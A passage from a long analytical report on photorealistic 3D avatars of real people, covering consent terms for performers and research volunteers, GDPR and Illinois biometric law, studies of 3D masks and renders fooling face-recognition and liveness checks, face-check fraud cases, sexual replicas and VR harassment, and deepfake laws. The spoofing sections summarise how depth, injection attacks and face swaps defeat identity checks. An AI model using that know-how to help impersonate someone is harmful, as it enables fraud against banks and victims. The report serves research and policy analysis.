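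Two clauses protect performers much less. One forbids producers to use fingerprints, palmprints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the film, but it leaves out face geometry, the biometric that a body scan is most certain to collect. The other requires a producer to notify the union if it licenses performances to an outside company to train a commercial generative AI system, and to meet on request to discuss the licence, but performers can't veto it. In an earlier set of answers to members, SAG-AFTRA said it could revisit the subject if the courts and the US Copyright Office found that training requires consent.

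| Act | Volunteers in Meta's public datasets | Screen performers under the 2026 US contract |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Written consent | Part of the job |
| Building a model | Within the research purpose on the form | Consent, but refusal can cost the job |
| Animating it | Not listed separately; the release includes animatable avatars | Consent, except for changes within the original script |
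| Passing it on | Allowed by the form; non-commercial licence | Seller stays responsible unless the union approves the buyer |
| Training other models | Within the research purpose on the form | Notice to the union and a meeting, when an outside company pays |

Advertisements are covered separately from film and television. *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (Johnston, Rothaus et al., 2025) describes their framework, in which a replica lets producers generate new performances without the performer present. In Britain, Screen Daily reported in December 2025 that 99% of those voting in a ballot by the performers' union Equity were prepared to refuse scanning on set. Turnout was 75% of 7,746 eligible members. The ballot was only indicative, IBC noted, so members would have needed a second, statutory vote before taking industrial action. Equity was using the result as leverage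 in contract talks with Pact, the producers' association.

### People nobody asked

Bystanders are not given a consent form, but researchers can sometimes record them lawfully on another basis. *RPEE-HEADS* (2024), a dataset for detecting heads in crowds, includes footage of staged experiments that a university ethics board approved. The rest of its footage shows the public on railway platforms and at concert entrances. A data protection officer at the research centre in Jülich, Germany, permitted the recording and distribution of this public footage under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, which allows processing for "legitimate interests" when the interests of the people recorded don't override them.

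This is 2D video, and most heads in a crowd are too small to make a good avatar, but the legal basis would be the same for sharper footage or for passers-by caught in a 3D scan of a street. People recorded on this basis have a right to object, which is of little use to someone who doesn't know the recording exists.

### When a face model is biometric data

The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that come from specific technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. It gives facial images as an example, but under its preamble photographs count only when someone processes them by technical means that permit identification. Article 9 forbids processing biometric data for the purpose of uniquely identifying a person, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Data can therefore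 meet the definition without falling under this prohibition if the holder does not process them for that purpose.

A Gaussian model of a recognisable head is clearly personal data. It plausibly counts as biometric data too, since software made it by measuring a face and anyone who has it can render a front view and run face recognition on it. A company that only renders the head in video calls has a good argument that Article 9 of the GDPR doesn't apply, because it isn't identifying anybody. That argument no longer holds if the company uses the same model to check who is wearing the headset.

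Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and any "scan of hand or face geometry", but not photographs. Before collecting this data, a private company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must destroy the data once the purpose is met, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company if that comes sooner. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The state's highest court ruled in 2023 that every scan was a separate violation, and legislators amended the act the following year so that repeated scans of one person by the same method count as one violation.

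The act also forbids companies to sell or otherwise profit from biometric identifiers, even with the subject's signed consent. If a head model counts as a scan of face geometry, a company could not sell it, which would be a problem for performers who want to license their own avatars.

The closest case concerned NBA 2K15, a basketball video game that let players put their own faces on their characters by holding still near a console camera and slowly turning their heads for about 15 minutes. Two players sued the publisher, Take-Two, arguing that it had not given the required disclosures. In 2017 a federal appeals court found that they could not sue in federal court because they had shown no material risk of harm. It remarked that no reasonable person could have thought the feature was doing anything other than scanning faces. The case ended without a ruling on whether the resulting avatar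 was itself a biometric identifier. Two years later, in a case against the Six Flags theme parks, the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue over a violation of the state's biometric privacy act without showing further injury, so a similar claim might fare better in a state court. Terms of service can also send a claim to private arbitration, as happened in 2023 when a federal judge in California ruled on a suit over Lensa, an app that turned selfies into stylised avatars.

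Other courts have read the definition both broadly and narrowly. In a 2017 case against Google, a federal judge in Illinois rejected the argument that face templates fall outside the act merely because software derives them from photographs. In 2024 a federal appeals court in California ruled for Meta, holding that the act does not cover a "face signature" that cannot identify anyone. That ruling doesn't bind Illinois courts.

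| What someone holds | GDPR | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|
| The photographs used for a capture | Personal data; not normally biometric | Excluded |
| A face-recognition template | Biometric; Article 9 applies when it serves to identify | Covered if it can identify the person |
| A head model used only for display | Personal data, plausibly biometric; Article 9 probably doesn't apply | Unsettled |
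| The same model used to recognise someone | Biometric; Article 9 applies | Very likely covered |

Given the facts of the Meta ruling, a photorealistic head model seems more likely than a face signature to be covered by the Illinois act. Meta's signatures were strings of numbers from which nobody could recover a face, whereas anyone who opens a good head model can see whose head it is. A defendant would answer that the model is closer to a photograph, which the act excludes. The rest of the body has less protection, because the act lists the hand and face but not torso shape or gait.

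### Children and the dead

Meta's volunteers were all adults, and Imperial's forms were written for adults. In other settings, a parent decides for a child. When an online service relies on consent, the GDPR requires a parent's authorisation for children under 16, and member states may lower that age to 13. Illinois accepts a release from a legally authorised representative, and the Six Flags case was about a 14-year-old whose thumbprint the park took for a season pass without a release. The 2026 film contract adds a ban on using a minor's replica for nudity or simulated sex. A parent who consents to the capture of an eight-year-old can hardly anticipate what the child will think of the model at age 25.

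The GDPR doesn't apply to dead people, though member states may pass their own rules. SAG-AFTRA's consent and payment terms do extend to deceased members, so in practice an estate negotiates. Research volunteers have no equivalent. Martinez and colleagues list what their consent forms contain, but don't mention what happens to the scans after a participant dies.

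## Can a 3D replica pass for the person it copies?

Researchers have fooled commercial face-recognition systems with 3D copies of faces since at least 2016. It is much less clear whether such copies fool people, because most tests are run on software. Criminals also beat face checks with fakes, but the reported cases mostly involve animated photos and face swaps, and none of the reports confirms the use of a 3D replica.

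### Why a flat photo fails

A face check has two parts. Face matching compares the face in the picture with the one on file, and a sharp photograph of the right person usually passes. Liveness detection then tests whether a live person is present, and the photograph should fail this test.

The photograph fails because it has no depth. The tip of the nose sits roughly 12 cm in front of the line between the ears. When someone turns their head by 20 degrees, the nose moves sideways relative to that line by about 4 cm (12 × sin 20°), and the far cheek starts to disappear. Turning a photograph by the same angle makes the whole face about 6% narrower and leaves the nose halfway between the ears. Software with an ordinary camera can therefore detect a flat picture by asking for a head turn. Some devices also measure depth with an infrared sensor, which registers a photograph as a flat sheet.

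A 3D replica contains depth information that a photograph lacks, so when software renders it from 20 degrees to the side, the nose shifts by the correct 4 cm. An avatar can also nod or smile on request, whereas a recording can't respond to a request its maker didn't foresee.

A depth sensor is harder to fool, because an avatar played on a screen is as flat as a photograph. A physical mask does have depth, however. The sensor also doesn't help against an injection attack, in which the attacker replaces the camera's data with rendered views before it reaches the checking software. So a replica mainly weakens tests that infer depth from movement in ordinary video, which are the only kind available to most websites.

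### Tests on face-recognition systems

Xu, Price and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual U*, built animated 3D face models of 20 volunteers from photographs and displayed them in virtual reality, so that the face moved in front of the camera as a real head would. Models built from the volunteers' online photos fooled four of five commercial face authentication systems, with success rates of 55% to 85%. Models built from a good indoor photo fooled all five every time. Vendors have had ten years to respond, so these rates are weak evidence about current products.

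Roberts (2019) reported in *Airport and Payment Facial Recognition Systems Fooled by Masks and Photos* that a team from the AI company Kneron had used high-quality 3D masks to deceive the Alipay and WeChat payment systems in shops in Asia. Kneron ran the test itself, and nobody lost money.

A mask that copies someone's face can still fool commercial face recognition devices. *UiAs* (2026), which proposes checking faces with wireless signals, tested this by having one participant register their face on a device and another wear a mask that copied the first person's appearance and face shape. The masks succeeded 64.17% of the time on average, ranging from 36.67% to 83.33% depending on the device, while flat fakes failed against most of the systems. This is the clearest recent evidence that depth helps an attacker. But someone has to make the mask and wear it in front of the device, which suits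 an attack on one chosen person better than large-scale fraud.

Online checks differ because the attacker controls the device. Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026), in *X-rated Compliance Theater*, tested ten services that estimate a visitor's age from a selfie for adult websites in Europe. They tried six kinds of fake input, making up to three attempts for each combination of service, input and delivery method.

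| Input | Services that accepted it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Live video with a social-media face filter | 9 |
| Live face swap | 8 |
| Recorded video of an adult | 8 |
| 3D face model | 7 |
| Still photograph | 4 |
| Video-game character | 4 |

These services estimate age and don't compare the visitor with a face on file, so the results are evidence about liveness checks but not about impersonation. The testers turned and zoomed 3D face meshes by hand in a web browser, and the meshes didn't need to resemble anyone in particular. Three services rejected the photograph but accepted the 3D face, as one would expect from the added depth. But the recorded video passed all seven services that the 3D face passed, and one more. Some of the checks were very weak, and one service accepted a still photograph after telling users to turn their heads.

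Lavermicocca and colleagues think the 3D faces failed at the other three services because they had no torso, unnatural backgrounds and none of the small movements of a living face. Recent avatars made from a single photo fix some of these problems. Lighting may be harder to get around. Two of the ten services flashed random colours from the screen and checked for their reflections on the face, and the 3D faces failed at both. A standard splat stores the lighting of the original capture in its colours, so it wouldn't reflect the flashes either, unless someone built a version that could. Both services accepted other fakes, so the flashes weren't enough on their own.

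The best test of requests for movement comes from Brno University of Technology. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) covers 108 live sessions with six volunteers, who appeared as themselves in 36 and wore someone else's face in 72, using one of two public face-swap programs. In each session the volunteer held still for two seconds, then performed a random series of actions, typically six, such as turning the head, smiling or covering the mouth. Meanwhile an existing deepfake detector, which its developers hadn't trained on either program, scored the video for signs of forgery.

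The AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen fake session gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine one, was 0.878 while the volunteers held still and 0.988 averaged over the actions. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The complete system let through 2 of the 72 fakes and turned away 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. It also took longer to accept each action from the fakes, with medians of 3.6 and 4.0 seconds for the two programs, against 3.1 seconds for a real face, though part of that delay came from the video processing.

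Asking for a head turn gave some of the best detection scores, but with six volunteers the differences were too uncertain to rank the requests. Smiles and other expressions brought no clear gain. Covering part of the face made detection worse against one program, with an AUC of 0.840 compared with 0.910 for holding still, possibly because that program has a setting for objects in front of the face.

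Firc and colleagues tested only 2D face swaps, which tend to show errors when the head turns far to the side. A 3D replica avoids much of that problem, so 0.988 is probably too optimistic for replicas. Avatars made from one photo can still look wrong from far to the side, though, so asking for a full profile view might expose them. None of these studies tested a photorealistic avatar of a real, identifiable person against current commercial checks, which would be the most useful experiment.

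### A face swap built from Gaussians

A face swap puts one person's face on another person's head and keeps the second person's movements. The usual programs work on flat pictures, frame by frame, and the new face tends to warp when the head turns far to the side. *A Controllable 3D Deepfake Generation Framework with Gaussian Splatting* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does the swap in 3D instead.

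Liu and colleagues start with an animatable Gaussian head of the person in the footage, attached to the FLAME mesh using Qian and colleagues' method. SimSwap, an existing 2D program, puts the new face on pictures of that person from many angles, and a second program cleans up the worst results. The software then adjusts the colour, opacity and other properties of the facial Gaussians until the rendered head matches the swapped pictures. Because it fits one head to all the pictures, a mistake in a single picture has less influence on the result. Liu and colleagues also reconstruct the room as a separate splat from a phone video and render the head inside it.

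One study compared its method with four others on seven people from the Munich recordings of Kirschstein and colleagues. Identity similarity measures how closely the result matches the person whose face it uses, pose error measures how far the head's pose is from the original, and 3D consistency measures how well the shape of the face agrees across views.

| Method | Identity similarity | Pose error (degrees) | 3D consistency | Frames per second |
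|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.671 | 9.0 | 0.794 | 14.45 |
| SimSwap | 0.736 | 9.7 | 0.682 | 3.29 |
| InfoSwap | 0.535 | 17.5 | 0.686 | 1.88 |
| DiffSwap | 0.264 | 13.0 | 0.689 | 0.43 |
| 3DSwap | 0.131 | 35.6 | 0.667 | Over 3 minutes per image |

SimSwap, which supplied the 3D method's training pictures, still produced the better likeness. It also did better on identity and pose when Liu and colleagues filmed three more people with a moving camera. The 3D method is less prone to distortion at extreme angles and expressions, though the paper shows this mainly in example pictures.

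The method ran at 14.45 frames a second, more than four times as fast as SimSwap but about half the rate of normal video. That speed counts only playback, which comes after 600,000 rounds of fitting for the head and another 300,000 for the swap. Live 2D face swapping is already common, as the Brno test shows, and several one-photo avatar systems play many times faster than this method, so speed wouldn't give an attacker much reason to switch to it.

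Liu and colleagues also argue that their fakes resist detectors that look for errors in depth. Their reasoning is sound. A 2D swap has no underlying shape, so the depth that software infers from one frame may contradict the next, while every frame of a 3D swap comes from the same head. But they also claim in the ethics section that their results hold up under both 2D and 3D deepfake detectors, and their experiments include neither kind.

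The 3D consistency score, which comes from a face-recognition network that reads depth images, doesn't fill the gap. Liu and colleagues had to estimate depth from the swapped pictures for the four competing methods, but for their own they rendered it directly from the FLAME mesh, which is smooth and consistent by construction. A detector on a video call would receive only the rendered views and would have to estimate depth from them. The reported lead of 0.794 over 0.682 therefore overstates the advantage their method would have against such a detector.

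### Can software or people tell?

In *Source-Face Authenticity Detection for 3D Gaussian Heads Reconstructed from a Single Portrait*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors can tell if a 3D Gaussian head was made from a genuine or a fake portrait. They collected genuine portraits from five datasets and made fake ones with nine forgery methods. They then turned all the portraits into 3D heads, using five systems that each need only one photo, and rendered about 361,000 pictures of the heads from angles up to 45 degrees from the front. The detectors had to judge each portrait from a single rendered picture.

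Seven existing detectors correctly judged whether a head came from a genuine or a fake portrait between 70.65% and 85.17% of the time. Gao and colleagues' own detector, which they first trained to recognise different views of the same head, reached 89.51%. It wrongly flagged about 9% of the heads from genuine portraits and missed about 12% of those from fake ones. It caught 98% of the fakes invented by an image generator and 90% of face swaps, but only 76% of portraits in which software had given a real person's photo a new expression. The existing detectors caught 49% to 70% of that last kind. The lower figures matter more here because an impersonator works from photos of a real person.

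3D reconstruction evidently removes some of the traces that forgery detectors look for, and Gao and colleagues give this as their reason for building a specialised detector. Someone could reconstruct a forged portrait as a 3D head and render pictures from it that are harder to recognise as forged.

However, the benchmark labels a head by the portrait it came from. If somebody takes a genuine photo of a colleague and turns it into an avatar without asking, the correct answer under this benchmark is "real". A bank or a relative on a video call needs a different answer, namely whether the picture on screen is a recording or a render. (The genuine portraits include the volunteers recorded in Munich and by Meta, and Gao and colleagues drew on the same datasets for the face swaps, a use the volunteers can hardly have expected when they signed.)

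*Learning Semantic Inpainting for Animatable Gaussian Head Avatars* (2026) comes closer to what the bank needs. It suggests that developers use avatars made with its method to train detectors that distinguish avatar renders from real images. This could work for that method, but detectors often do badly on fakes from software they weren't trained on, as Firc and colleagues point out, and new avatar systems appear every few months. Even among the five reconstruction methods in Gao and colleagues' benchmark, their detector's accuracy ranged from 84% to 95%.

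None of these studies gives an error rate for human viewers. Liu and colleagues didn't show their videos to a panel, Gao and colleagues tested only software, and Zhao and colleagues' viewer study doesn't include one. The best evidence that live fakes can fool people comes from crime. Firc and colleagues cite a widely reported case in which a finance worker paid out 25 million US dollars after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. A single case doesn't show how many people would have noticed the fake, and this one wasn't confirmed to involve a 3D replica.

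### Fraud on record

Most of the other cases come from China, where face checks are part of everyday payments and government services. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that Shanghai prosecutors charged two people over a scheme that began in 2018. They turned high-definition photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths, and a government-run platform accepted the videos as live.

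*谁在出卖我们的人脸信息？* ("Who is selling our face data?"; 颜, 闫 and 陈, 2020), a Xinhua news agency investigation, describes a similar group. Police in Shenzhen began investigating after someone used a resident's driving licence to absorb another driver's penalty points. They arrested 13 people in several provinces who had been selling fake registrations and face payments to other criminals. These suspects, too, made moving videos from photographs.

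Police in Hangzhou arrested four people over videos generated from still photos. According to the AI Incident Database's *Criminal Group Uses AI Deepfake Technology to Steal Personal Data*, the group broke into accounts on major platforms, sold the personal data it found to fraud syndicates and reportedly earned 200,000 yuan.

The sums individual thieves steal can be small. The OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people, got into 23 accounts with face-swapping software and stole 15,996 yuan. A court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison. Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo* describes a student in Changsha who bought a program that generated face videos for one payment platform and took more than 50,000 yuan from other people's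 bank cards in four months.

None of these reports mentions a 3D model. The case most likely to have involved one is in RADII's *China's Facial Recognition Data is for Sale*, which describes a group in Zhejiang province that used stolen data to open 547 Alipay accounts for the sign-up bonuses and passed a face check for every one. RADII doesn't say whether the faces were flat or three-dimensional, but the court's judgment probably would. With so few cases, nearly all from one country, we can't conclude that nobody has used a 3D model to commit this kind of fraud.

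### Do criminals need 3D?

The sceptical argument is that thieves have no reason to use 3D while 2D fakes still work. In 2020, sellers on Chinese shopping sites offered photo-animating software for 35 yuan and stolen face data for as little as half a yuan per person (Chen, 2020, *Investigation Reveals Your Face Worth Just 7 Cents to Scammers in China*). Flat fakes have passed checks that ask for nods and blinks since at least 2018. A live face swap needs only one public photo, and it can follow instructions because a real person is moving underneath it. In the test of age checks, an ordinary recorded video got past every service that a 3D face did. At 700 yuan per account, extra work on each victim would reduce the profit.

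Three things count against this argument, though not equally. First, it depends on the checks staying as weak as they are. RADII describes how Chinese apps stopped relying on ID photos and began asking users to nod or blink, after which sellers began offering animated photos. Random requests for movement are a plausible next step, and in the Brno test such requests stopped 70 of 72 face swaps. If banks adopt them widely, thieves will look for fakes that survive a turned head, and the masks in the *UiAs* tests already get past systems that stop most flat fakes. Thieves might instead use better 2D programs, since one of the two in the Brno test already worked fairly well with a hand over the face.

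The second is cost. One-photo avatar systems have left 2D fakes only slightly cheaper than 3D replicas, but that alone gives no one a reason to switch if the 2D fake already works.

Third, the records are unlikely to show whether a 3D replica was used, because banks, victims and journalists see only the rendered views, and a video rendered from an avatar looks like any other fake video. The program that the Changsha student bought could have built a 3D model or animated a photo, and nobody reporting the case had much reason to ask which. The two methods also overlap, because software that makes a photo nod has to work out, at least roughly, which parts of the face stick out. The lack of reported 3D cases is therefore weak evidence that none have happened.

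The point about stronger checks is the strongest of the three, but it is a prediction. For now, animated photos and live face swaps are a bigger threat to banks than 3D replicas. Police are more likely than banks to notice if that changes, because a 3D replica leaves a model file on its maker's computer, which police could look for when they seize equipment.

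## What happens when people are put into sexual or abusive scenes as 3D avatars?

Hobbyists were already making and trading sexual 3D models of celebrities and former girlfriends in 2019, when the models still looked like video-game characters. Most of the evidence since then concerns flat fake images, or harassment in virtual reality (VR), where people's avatars seldom look like them. Laws on fake intimate images mostly punish publication, but someone can use a 3D replica without publishing anything.

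### A trade in look-alikes

*People are having sex with 3D avatars of their exes and celebrities* (Cole and Maiberg, 2019), an investigation for the news site Motherboard, is the most detailed account of the trade. It centres on a program for building sexual scenes in VR, which had 7,600 forum members and almost 8,000 people paying to support its development. Those numbers are a poor guide to how many real people the users copied, because the program also works with invented characters.

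Cole and Maiberg found dozens of models of celebrities, nearly all of them women. Most were posted under nicknames, because the forum's rules allowed look-alikes as long as the post left out the person's real name and any real photos. Users shared the files through download links, and some collected money for their work. A general marketplace for 3D models was selling likenesses of two film actresses for $19.95 and $18.95. Buyers could load these models into pornographic software, though the marketplace itself wasn't a pornographic site.

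Several users described recreating former girlfriends from photographs, and one advised the others to get their current girlfriends to pose for pictures for this purpose. A seller of 3D accessories told the reporters that people on the forums would offer a photo of a wife or girlfriend and ask for a matching model. The program's developer disapproved of copying real people without consent and promised to remove any model of an ex from the official chat server, but admitted having little control over what people did with the software.

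Cole and Maiberg thought nobody would mistake any of these models for a real picture. That is much less reassuring now that people can make a far closer likeness from one ordinary photo. Two years before the investigation, researchers at Newcastle University (2017) warned that VR pornography with models of real people could become a new form of revenge porn.

Recent reporting has mostly covered flat images. According to 404 Media's *The Most Dejected I've Ever Felt* (2026), a single chatbot generated about three million sexualised images around New Year 2026. No one knows how many people make photorealistic 3D replicas for the same purpose, and reporters have no post to find when a replica stays on its maker's computer.

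### What a replica adds

A 3D replica can produce new views and performances on demand, so its user can direct a sexual scene as it happens. In the program that Cole and Maiberg investigated, users wearing a headset could touch and move the figure, and some connected it to a sex toy that moved in time with the scene. The same features have harmless uses, and one creator had used the software to stand in a planned kitchen with his wife.

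Anyone who downloads the replica gets the same control. The closest 2D equivalent is an AI image generator adapted to produce images of one particular person. 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* describes platforms that make money from AI models used this way, with celebrities, influencers and athletes among the targets. Tech Policy Press' *How the AI Deepfake Boom Is Outpacing Europe's Safeguards* points out that fakes also let people get what sex workers sell without paying for it. A replica that performs on request would be a closer substitute for that work than a still image.

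Avatar systems estimate the body under a person's clothes, so a naked replica made from ordinary photos combines the person's real face with an invented body. This does little to protect the person, because other viewers don't know which parts the software generated.

### Impersonation and harassment in shared spaces

In social VR, where users meet in shared virtual rooms as avatars, an impostor could also harm someone by wearing their face while insulting or groping other people. There is little evidence that this happens. Lin, Rack and colleagues (2024), in *Usability, Acceptance, and Trust of Privacy Protection Mechanisms and Identity Management*, describe the risk as rising but give no count of cases. They also note that users often choose stylised or fantasy avatars, which leaves an impostor fewer faces to copy.

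Lin and colleagues sent 52 volunteers into a virtual exhibition with ten photorealistic avatars, several of them "doppelgangers" with the same face and name. Volunteers could put on virtual goggles that marked suspected impostors, and they had to confirm their own identity by how they moved before sending friend requests or banning anyone. The confirmation was designed to always succeed, so the study measured what people thought of such checks, not whether the checks would catch an impostor. Repeated checks made participants more confident in their privacy, but learning about the risks may have made them less willing to share personal information. As Zhang and colleagues point out, an ordinary login doesn't solve the problem, because it identifies the headset's wearer to the platform but not to the other people in the room.

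Harassment is much better documented. Porta, Frerich and colleagues (2023), in *Sexual Violence in Virtual Reality*, reviewed 47 articles and cite findings that nearly half of women in social VR have been sexually harassed there. Four studies of online play more generally found rates from 34.2% to 84.3%, probably largely because they defined harassment differently. Gerritse, Folpmers and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Harms in Social VR*, found that researchers still have no agreed terms for harmful behaviour. Another survey, cited in *Building Proactive and Instant-Reactive Safety Designs to Address Harassment* (2025), found that 42% of players had witnessed harassment.

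*Avatar Appearance and Behavior of Potential Harassers Affect Users' Perceptions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeats a popular figure from another source, that VRChat, a large social VR platform, sees one incident of abuse every seven minutes. That is about 206 incidents a day, which would be remarkably low for a platform that recently had about 60,000 people online at once. The figure makes more sense as the rate at which observers came across abuse in the rooms they visited.

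Software can detect some of this behaviour. For *HarassGuard*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 14 volunteers act out punching, stalking, blocking and ordinary play in VR, then used the recordings to train an AI model that processes images and text. The model distinguished harassment from harmless behaviour 88% of the time, but sorted clips into the right one of four categories only 69% of the time. All the clips were staged and used the same type of avatar. The system also needs either a virtual camera following every user or a bystander who records, so a platform would have to monitor everyone to protect them. It cannot detect what someone does alone with a replica on a private computer.

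### How it feels to have one's avatar abused

Porta and colleagues report that women have described attackers cornering their avatars in a virtual room and holding them there. Interviews and case reports describe some victims feeling the assault in their own bodies and some reliving earlier abuse. Blackwell, Ellison and colleagues (2019) interviewed 25 users for *Harassment in Social Virtual Reality* and found that what people counted as harassment was highly personal.

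Taking off the headset, a common suggestion to victims of abuse in VR, doesn't help someone whose replica is in the scene without them. *Virtual emotions and Criminal Law* recounts that after a tester on Meta's platform reported being groped in 2021, Meta concluded in an internal report that the tester should have switched on a protective bubble. The article also discusses legal scholar Mary Anne Franks's point that people treat VR as real enough to work as therapy but dismiss harm in it as unreal.

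The best controlled evidence is more mixed. Tschanter, Merz and Wienrich (2026) put 52 people in a VR scene with another character who either behaved neutrally or harassed them. In the script, published beforehand in *Towards Understanding Harassment in Social Virtual Reality* (Tschanter, Merz and colleagues, 2025), the participant is building with blocks when the harasser complains, then insults them, throws things, knocks the building over and moves in close.

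Harassment had no significant effect on mood, self-esteem or bodily arousal. But harassed participants reported a stronger sense that their body had changed, attributed more of their own attitudes and feelings to the avatar, and more often wanted to be anonymous in public spaces. The scene was short, scripted and not sexual. If the groups were equal, each had 26 people, and the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The lack of a significant effect on mood therefore doesn't contradict the interviews.

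We don't yet know whether abuse hurts more when the avatar looks like its user, which is the most important question for 3D replicas. Tschanter and colleagues' 2025 design proposed giving some participants an avatar generated from their own photograph and the others a generic one. They expected the look-alike group to suffer more, but the results they report compare harassment with neutral behaviour, not the two kinds of avatar. People can react strongly even when the avatar doesn't look like them. The University of Bologna's *Men embodying women in VR report strong emotional reactions to verbal harassment* (2025) describes an experiment in which young men reacted strongly when somebody verbally harassed the female avatar they were controlling.

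All these participants were present and in control of their avatars. The nearest evidence on people whose likeness is used in their absence comes from flat images. Porta and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 19 studies with 32,247 adults, mostly about sharing intimate images. Between 7.2% and 17.6% reported being victims, depending on the behaviour, and a smaller group of studies linked victimisation with anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts. Those victims knew that the images existed, but somebody may never find out that a former partner keeps a replica of them at home.

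### Does private use harm anyone?

Suppose a man builds a replica of his former girlfriend, uses it alone and later deletes it, and neither she nor anyone else ever finds out. Defenders of private use argue that this is no worse than a daydream. One creator told Cole and Maiberg that his models were like "clay busts, or notebook sketches", and that he had recreated an ex only to sit across a table from her again. Most people accept private sexual fantasies about a real person but condemn a private deepfake of the same person, and it is hard to say what the difference is. The philosopher Carl Öhman called this "the pervert's dilemma" in 2020.

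In response to the hobbyists, the law lecturer John Danaher told Cole and Maiberg that nobody should make such representations without the consent of the person they show. This principle needs a further reason, because people don't need consent to daydream about someone. A replica differs from a daydream because it exists outside its maker's head, and other people can open it, including anyone who steals the laptop it is stored on. Danaher gave a similar warning to people who make sexual models of themselves. One creator who made scenes mainly for his own use had shared screenshots, and sometimes the full file, with the community.

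Öhman's own answer was that the difference appears only when we consider the practice as a whole, which overwhelmingly targets women and exploits their unequal position. The models Cole and Maiberg found fit that description, since the two reporters could name only two models of men.

None of this shows that the deleted, undiscovered replica hurt the former girlfriend, but making it may still have wronged her. Someone who secretly watches a neighbour undress wrongs the neighbour even if nobody finds out, and most people would think so without evidence of distress. A maker who got a girlfriend to pose under a pretext has also deceived her, whatever happens to the file afterwards. The argument from privacy is stronger against criminal law than against moral criticism, because police can rarely find an unshared replica unless they are already searching the computer for another reason.

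### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

In 2023, classmates used AI tools to make fake nude pictures of two high-school students from photos on their social media profiles. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) traces the main US law on the subject, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (US Congress, 2025), to that case. The Act created a crime and a removal duty, which apply differently to a 3D replica.

The crime is knowingly publishing a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online. If the person is an adult, the forgery must be published without their consent, must not show something they voluntarily exposed in public or concern a matter of public interest, and must either cause harm or be intended to. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor. Consent to making an image doesn't count as consent to publishing it, which would help a performer who agreed only to be scanned.

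A digital forgery is an intimate depiction, made with software, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of the individual. The 2019 models would not meet this definition, and some images that do real damage might not either. *The Most Dejected I've Ever Felt* describes a case in which harassers set up a subscription page in a woman's name with fake nude pictures. A friend who warned her thought the pictures didn't look real.

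A photorealistic video rendered from a replica could pass the test, but the model file is a harder case. The act takes its definition of an intimate depiction from a 2022 statute, which relies on an older federal definition of "visual depiction" that includes stored data a computer can convert into an image. A file of Gaussians fits that definition well. But someone who opens the file sees a figure they can turn and pose, and no reasonable person would take that for a recording. A prosecutor would have to persuade the court to judge the file by the pictures it produces. An avatar that is clothed until the user changes it is harder still, since the file as shared may depict nothing intimate.

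Since May 2026, platforms built around user-generated content have had to remove an intimate depiction within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. This removal duty looks wider because it covers intimate depictions published without consent and doesn't repeat the word "indistinguishable", so it arguably reaches crude look-alikes too. The US House of Representatives' *House Report 119-82*, on the House version of the bill, supports a narrower reading, since it describes the target as realistic computer-generated images and videos. A marketplace for 3D models plausibly counts as a platform, though the act's examples of user content are messages, videos, images, games and audio.

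The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". This works for a photograph that people repost unchanged, but moving the camera around a replica in one-degree steps gives 360 different pictures of a single pose, none identical to the one the victim reported. Deleting a few Gaussians also produces a different file. The victim must also give enough information for the platform to find each item, which is difficult if the file circulates in a closed group.

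Miers criticises the law from the opposite side, as "a weapon of mass censorship". The Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that don't remove material, and the law protects platforms from liability when they remove material in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful. A cautious platform would probably take down any 3D model that somebody complains about, including legitimate art and satire.

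Making a replica and using it privately isn't an offence under the act, but threatening to publish a forgery in order to intimidate, extort or cause distress is. The maximum sentence is 18 months when the victim is an adult. An ex who uses a replica for blackmail therefore commits a crime even if nobody else has seen it. Sexual images of children fall under separate, stricter laws that also punish possession.

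### England and the EU

England and Wales go further. Sharing a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent was already an offence, and since early 2026 it has also been an offence to create one or ask someone else to create one. Creating one is an offence whatever the maker's motive, even if nobody else sees the image. The image must appear to be a photograph or film of the person, so the test again depends on realism.

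A prosecutor could argue that the creation offence covers each session in which somebody views a 3D replica. While viewing a downloaded fake photograph doesn't create anything in the ordinary sense of the word, opening a replica makes software draw new pictures of the victim dozens of times a second, from angles the user chooses. It is uncertain whether courts would accept this argument for pictures that vanish as soon as the headset has shown them, and whether building the model is an offence before anybody renders it.

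The European Union's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise producing or altering "images, videos or similar material" to make it appear that someone is engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then making it accessible to the public. "Similar material" could include a 3D file. The offence applies only if the person did not consent and the conduct is likely to cause serious harm, and it does not cover private creation. Member states have until June 2027 to comply and may go further. France already has a specific offence for sexual deepfakes, and Italy punishes unlawful dissemination of AI-made content, according to the European Commission's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026).

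| Law | Sharing the 3D file | Sharing a rendered view | Private creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal offence | Arguable | Covered if it could pass for real | Not covered, but threats to publish are |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty | Arguable | Covered on request, with identical copies | Not covered |
| Offences in England and Wales | Arguable | Covered if it looks like a photo or film | Covered for realistic views; unclear for the file |
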